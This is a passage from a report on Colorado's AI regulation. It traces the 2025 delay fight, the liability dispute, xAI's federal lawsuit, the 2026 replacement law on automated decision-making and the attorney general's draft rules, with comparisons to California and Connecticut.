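The House tried the next night, as The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025) recounts. At about 10:30 p.m. Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, moved to add the delay to an unrelated bill about the attorney general's handling of discovery requests. The bill needed preliminary approval by midnight. Titone talked for most of an hour. House leaders then forced a vote, which Lindstedt won, but Titone and Representative Yara Zokaie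 offered more amendments. Titone was still discussing one of them at midnight, when the bill died.

She argued that companies had already had plenty of time and would try to repeal the law if given more. Rodriguez, who was calmer, said in KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers leave Capitol with the clock still ticking on AI law* (2025) that the difficulty had been balancing business and consumer interests, and "I don't think that extending the date would've changed any of that."

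### The special session opens

Polis called legislators back on August 21, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million, and added the AI law to the agenda. Rodriguez had told Axios Denver that debating AI in the session would be "distracting" and "messy", according to The Denver Gazette's *Amend or repeal?*, but he hoped for an agreement to restrain an industry he compared to "kids running with scissors". The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora feared the law would drive away employers and cost millions of dollars to implement, and they asked legislators to stop it from taking effect in February, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025).

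Legislators introduced four competing bills. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, proposed to repeal the law and state that existing discrimination law applied to any technology. A House bill, HB25B-1009, would have limited the law to employment and public safety, exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and delayed it until August 2027. A committee killed the bill 8-4, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *HB25B-1009* (2025). Representative Michael Carter, a Democrat, led a bipartisan bill with industry support, HB25B-1008, which would have replaced most of the law with a few disclosures.

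In his own bill, the "Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act" (SB25B-004), Rodriguez too was now proposing to repeal the impact assessments, the risk programmes and the appeal. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) would have required a company to tell people before a decision that it was using an algorithmic system, and to name the product and its developer. Within 30 days of using the system, the company would have had to list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the output. People could then have seen their data and corrected mistakes. Unions and consumer groups backed the bill, and the ACLU of Colorado promoted it in *Coloradans Announce AI Sunshine Act to Protect Communities from Tech Discrimination* as cutting red tape for businesses and public agencies.

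### Joint and several liability

The most disputed clause made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when a deployer's use of a system led to a violation of law. Suppose the hotel applicant sues for age discrimination and wins $100,000, and the court finds the hotel company 70 percent at fault and the software maker 30 percent. Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* sets out Colorado's usual rule for injury suits, which is that each defendant pays only its own share. The hotel company would owe $70,000 and the software maker $30,000. If the hotel company were bankrupt, the applicant would get only $30,000.

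Under joint and several liability, she could collect the full $100,000 from the software maker, which would then have to recover $70,000 from the hotel company. If the hotel company is bankrupt, the software maker loses the $70,000 and she is still paid in full.

The bill created no new right to sue, but the clause applied to violations of other laws, including discrimination laws under which people could already sue. A developer could escape shared liability by proving that the deployer had misused the system, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that the developer either could not have foreseen it or had expressly prohibited it.

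At Thursday's committee hearing, Rodriguez defended the liability clause by asking Adams Price, who chaired the Colorado Technology Association's board, whether a developer should be liable if a customer uses its system unmodified and as intended and the system causes harm. Price replied that "someone should have liability", but not both companies, because developers have no relationship with the people affected and cannot see how customers use the system. The Sum & Substance reported the exchange in *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*.

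Rodriguez had a good point that deployers may not know why the software they bought is biased. But the ordinary rule already lets a court assign most of the fault to the developer in such a case, so joint liability mattered most when one company could not pay or the applicant could sue only one of them. Joint liability would have protected applicants well, but a small startup could have owed far more than its share if a customer went bankrupt. Even the governor's technology office warned that the clause could create "substantial legal liability" for the state.

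### The deal and its collapse

The committee voted 4-3 on Thursday to pass SB25B-004. By Sunday, committee amendments had exempted developers of fully open-source systems and banks' anti-fraud tools, and let public bodies answer some requests through the open-records law. On the Senate floor that evening, Rodriguez dropped the list of 20 characteristics. Companies would instead provide a general description and the most influential characteristics if a person asked.

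He also replaced the liability clause. The new version removed the misuse defence and made the developer jointly liable if the customer had used the system for its intended or advertised purpose, had used it in a way the developer intended or could reasonably anticipate, or had not materially altered the output with its own data and judgement. A developer that paid more than its share could recover the difference from the deployer. The Senate adopted the amendment, but Rodriguez then withdrew it to keep negotiating. Carter's side, meanwhile, had cut its bill to a delay until October 2026.

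Leading Democrats told colleagues on Sunday night that they had the framework of a deal. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reported that it began to fall apart on Monday morning, mainly over liability. "Big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability", Rodriguez told the Senate. He said business, labour, educators and consumer advocates had come together on it. He overstated the agreement. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) reported that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce also opposed the liability provision, which it called "harmful".

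More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill, according to an Axios Denver analysis of state records quoted in Simon's *Colorado's AI Act*. Amazon, major health care companies and a coalition of technology chief executives each hired several. Simon, who favours the law, attributes all 150 to the industry, but such records also include other interests. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) shows that the lobbyists registered on SB 25-318 that spring included one monitoring the bill for the teachers' union AFT Colorado.

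Schools and state agencies had their own reasons to want more time. Groups representing school boards and school executives said they could not afford to comply by February. Hospitals had signed the May 2024 industry letter, whose signatories complained that legislators had not addressed most of their concerns. State agencies disagreed about which of their systems the law covered, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025). The Judicial Department thought the law applied to software that scores people on probation, so it asked for seven full-time positions and received half a position.

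On Monday afternoon Rodriguez gave up on the rewrite and changed his bill to only delay the law's implementation. "It became impossible to iron out a path forward that works for everyone", he told the Senate. He also defended his liability proposal, asking whether companies whose systems decide who gets hired or receives medical care should "ever be held to account". The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that the Senate passed the delay 32-2. Titone took her name off the bill, saying she would not support "kicking the can down the road". Business groups thanked Rodriguez for the extra time.

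Simon considered the outcome a defeat for the industry because every duty in the 2024 law survived. But Rodriguez himself had just proposed to repeal many of them, so both sides wanted to replace the law.

The House passed the delay 48-14 on Tuesday, August 26, with 12 Democrats voting no, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025) noted that the House had first backed an October 1 start date before accepting the Senate's date. Polis signed the bill on August 28, moving the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, about seven weeks after the end of the next regular session.

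## The lawsuit, the 2026 replacement and its rules

The August 2025 delay gave Colorado ten months to rewrite the 2024 law. Meanwhile, in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a national AI framework, sought to undercut state AI laws and criticised Colorado's in particular, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which generally takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Four months later, the administration joined a lawsuit against the Colorado law.

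### xAI's claims

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Attorney General Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 law. The Justice Department joined xAI's side on April 24. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) notes that this was the first federal move against a state AI law under Trump's order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims under four parts of the Constitution. Colorado has not answered them in court because the parties paused the case before the state's answer was due in June.

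xAI argued that the law would violate free speech by forcing developers to rework their models to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The state could reply that the law's central duty concerned decisions about people, and that discrimination law already regulates conduct such as rejecting a job applicant. Grok's answers on those subjects would have mattered only if a customer used Grok to make such decisions. It is less clear how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech.

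The equal protection claim concerned the 2024 law's exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI said Colorado had approved one kind of discrimination while banning another. The Justice Department added that outputs will always differ between groups, and that companies afraid of liability would adjust their systems by race or sex until the differences disappeared. The law covered only unlawful differences, so a company could have kept any it could justify, but a cautious company might have removed those too. The exemption was probably the provision most vulnerable to the equal protection claim.

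xAI also relied on the Commerce Clause, which courts read as limiting state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate trade. Colorado could answer that it treated local and outside companies alike. However, Rodriguez had himself predicted that companies would adopt the strictest state's rule everywhere, which helps xAI's argument. The remaining claim was due process, which requires, among other things, that a law be clear enough to follow. The disputed term "substantial factor" would have been an easy target.

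Rodriguez thought the suit had no merit and expected the courts to uphold states' right to regulate AI. Weiser, who had to defend the law, was "already skeptical" of it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

### What the court ordered

On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung halted enforcement of the law at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser, who pointed out that legislators might replace the law. Reports that a federal court had halted enforcement and reports that Weiser had agreed to suspend it were therefore both correct. Chung did not rule on whether the law was constitutional.

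The *Minute Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado bars Weiser from beginning any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make that request. The order also covers any replacement law from the 2026 session and, as worded, protects every company, not just xAI.

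The new law therefore starts on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general cannot yet enforce it. If the state adopts its rules on December 31, xAI has until January 28 to file, and the court then needs time to decide. Companies that ignore the law risk no penalty under it while the order stands. As of its last update on November 16, the docket shows only a lawyer's withdrawal since April.

### The work group and Rodriguez's changes

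Polis had convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group included Loren Furman, the Chamber's president, and Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, and its members negotiated in private for about six months. They published their draft on March 17, 2026, with Polis's strong support, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* (2026).

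The draft replaced bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk with notices to consumers. It also settled the liability question that had caused the August 2025 deal to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that developers would be liable for discriminatory results when customers used their products as designed, and deployers would be liable when they altered a product or used it in a way the developer had not intended. Liz Peetz, a Comcast vice president who took part in the negotiations, called liability the hardest issue.

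Rodriguez introduced the draft as SB 26-189 on May 1, twelve days before the session ended. His main change was to the right to cure, which lets a company fix a violation before the attorney general sues. Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reported that he had called the work group's version a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and that he cut the period from 90 days to 60 and ended the right in 2030.

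He also tried privately to restore impact assessments, with some legal protection for companies that completed them. Venture capitalists and startups objected, and members of the work group were pleading with legislators not to change the text. Rodriguez gave up the idea to save the bill.

The Senate passed the bill 34-1 on May 7 and the House passed it 57-6 two days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill's co-sponsors included Senator Baisley, who had tried to repeal the 2024 law, and Representative Titone, who had talked until midnight to stop that law from being delayed. Polis signed the bill on May 14.

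Most of the signed text, apparently including its repeal of the 2024 law, takes effect only on January 1, 2027, but the 2024 law's duties were due to start on June 30, 2026. On a literal reading, only the court order kept Weiser from enforcing that law during the six months in between. Privacy lawyers have nonetheless treated the 2024 law as defunct.

### What the 2026 law covers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT). ADMT processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. It need not be AI. The definition excludes calculators, databases, simple spreadsheets, and tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review.

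The new law also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their usage policies prohibit such use. It drops the duty of care and the diversity exemption, the main targets of xAI's speech and equal protection claims. These changes may leave xAI with less to sue about.

ADMT is "covered" if it materially influences a consequential decision. Its output must be more than a trivial (de minimis) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The list of consequential decisions is much the same as in the 2024 law, but no longer includes legal services.

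The replacement law has no exemption for small companies, though it exempts some large ones. Insurers keep their exemption for insurance business. Organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, mostly need to give patients only a general notice. UnitedHealth, one of Rodriguez's original examples, would probably avoid most of the duties again.

### The rejected applicant under the new law

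The 58-year-old hotel applicant from the earlier example would still learn that software had scored her. The hotel company must give notice before using the score, though a prominent link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language, and explain her rights. It must also tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and what types of personal data the software used and where the data came from.

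If the software misread her employment dates, she can have them corrected. She cannot demand that the score be corrected, because the law excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can also ask for a human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The 2024 law offered an appeal without specifying what the reviewer had to do. Under the new law, the reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, consider primary evidence such as the applicant's résumé, and not simply default to the score. That is a real improvement if the applicant can get a review, but a company with thousands of applicants might well argue that reviewing them all would cost too much.

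The software maker must document its product's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data. It must also provide instructions for monitoring and human review, and tell the hotel company about important updates. It no longer has to describe how it tested for discrimination, and the hotel company no longer has to assess or review the system. Neither company has a duty under this law to find out whether the software marks down older applicants in general.

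She can still sue under existing discrimination law. The court would divide fault between the companies, and the 2026 law adds no joint and several liability. The software maker is liable only if the hotel company used the product in a way the maker intended, advertised or agreed to. The law generally voids contract clauses that would make the hotel company pay for the maker's share of the fault. The court order does not affect these lawsuits, so the rules on fault could be the first part of the law to matter in practice.

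According to The Sum & Substance, Rodriguez told the Colorado Chamber's podcast that he believed this liability would encourage developers to test their products before selling them. It may encourage some to do so, but an applicant who sues can no longer count on the companies having written assessments that she could use as evidence.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice, correction and review duties. He must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time position.

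### Rodriguez's verdict and the dispute over assessments

Rodriguez told the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee on May 5 that the 2024 law could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending. He joked that legislators could have built their own ballroom with it. He told the Chamber's podcast that the replacement was "just like a notice bill". At the signing, he said of the 2024 law, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

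Money probably mattered, given how many lobbyists worked on the 2025 bills, but it does not explain everything, because schools, state agencies, Polis and Weiser also objected. Rodriguez told the committee that the new bill was a response to the Trump administration's different direction on AI, yet he said on the podcast that he had not written it to satisfy federal objections. Both statements can be true if federal hostility weakened his bargaining position without determining the text.

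Business groups and Polis argued that the 2024 law was unworkable. Peetz thought companies of any size could meet the new requirements, including small ones that used AI only to screen résumés. According to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*, Senator Lisa Frizell, a Republican co-sponsor, said the old law had driven some technology businesses away, though she did not name any.

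Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who advises on policy at New York University's centre for business and human rights, told The Denver Post that dropping the assessments was "the wrong choice". She argued that they can catch bias before someone is denied a loan or medical care because of it, and that being burdensome does not make them bad. Jim Samuel, who studies AI at Rutgers University, preferred the new approach. He argued that data reflect human bias, that AI can never be perfect, and that adjusting the data would have unintended consequences. He said the law should instead give people explanations and protect them when discrimination is found.

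Samuel gives a good reason not to demand perfectly unbiased software, but the 2024 law required only reasonable care. His alternative also depends on people discovering discrimination, which is hard when each applicant sees only her own explanation. Rosenblat has the better argument on this point, although a company that chose a flattering measure of fairness could have completed an assessment without preventing much discrimination. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said the new law puts more of the work on the individual, but he still considered it a start.

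### The attorney general's rules

Much of the law's strength depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. Weiser's office published a first draft on August 11. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis". The first would treat a factor as de minimis only if its effect was trifling or incidental. The second would include any factor that was not a "substantial factor", bringing back the phrase that had caused much trouble in 2024.

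Suppose the hotel's recruiter reads the applicant's résumé, interviews her and gives her score a little weight. The score would count under the first reading but might not under the second. Under both readings, if the recruiter saw a low score and then rejected her, the score would be presumed to have influenced the decision, and the company would need evidence to show otherwise.

The law requires only a description of the decision and the software's role. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also require the main reasons for a rejection, in specific terms, and citing "internal standards" would not be enough. If a score was one of those reasons, the company would have to disclose it and the data behind it. A company that could not explain how its software had influenced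 a decision would violate the law, which could rule out some opaque systems.

A revised draft followed on October 6. The US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the draft's choice of the second, narrower reading of "de minimis" but objected to much of the rest. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may agree with the software for independent reasons. That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption, and it has the records that the applicant lacks.

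The Chamber also opposed naming every source of personal data, and said the law required only categories. This reading is weak, since the law lists "types, categories, and sources" separately. The Chamber's practical objection, that an employer may not know where a data broker got the information, is stronger. The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months to comply. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and the Chamber pointed out that this promise would not bind the office.

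Technology and banking groups made similar complaints at the public hearing on October 26, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. But Kara Williams, counsel for the privacy group EPIC, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The narrower reading of "de minimis" gives her some support, because a company could again decide for itself that its software played only a minor part.

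### California and Connecticut

California's rules on automated decisions also start on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two states:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits | Businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, such as about $28 million a year |
| Role of the software | Materially influences a decision | Replaces human decision-making |
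| Notice beforehand | That the company uses the software | Also how the software works and how to opt out |
| Afterwards | Explanation, data correction, and human review if commercially reasonable | Access to the output and how the company used it, and a human appeal if the company offers no opt-out, with exceptions |

If the recruiter understood the score, weighed it with other information and had the authority to decide, California's rules would not cover the hotel's software, but Colorado's law could. However, the reading that Weiser's office chose in October involves similar questions about the human decision-maker, which brings Colorado closer to California. Where California's rules do apply, people get more information in advance than in Colorado.

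Connecticut, whose failed 2024 bill left Rodriguez to proceed alone, passed its own law in 2026. It deals mostly with employment discrimination. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the law's first duties began on October 1. When employers give the federally required advance notice of mass layoffs, they must now disclose whether AI was involved. Colorado's law has no such requirement.

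### December 2026

No report of final rules had appeared by early December, less than a month before the deadline. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still expected Colorado's law to start on January 1. The xAI case remains the most direct federal threat to the law, and the court has not yet considered any of the constitutional claims.

The people responsible for the law are also changing. Voters elected Weiser governor in November, so he will be able to sign or veto any further amendments. His successor as attorney general will take over enforcement and replace him as the defendant in xAI's suit. Rodriguez leaves the Senate in January 2027 because of term limits, so other legislators will decide whether to let the right to cure expire in 2030.
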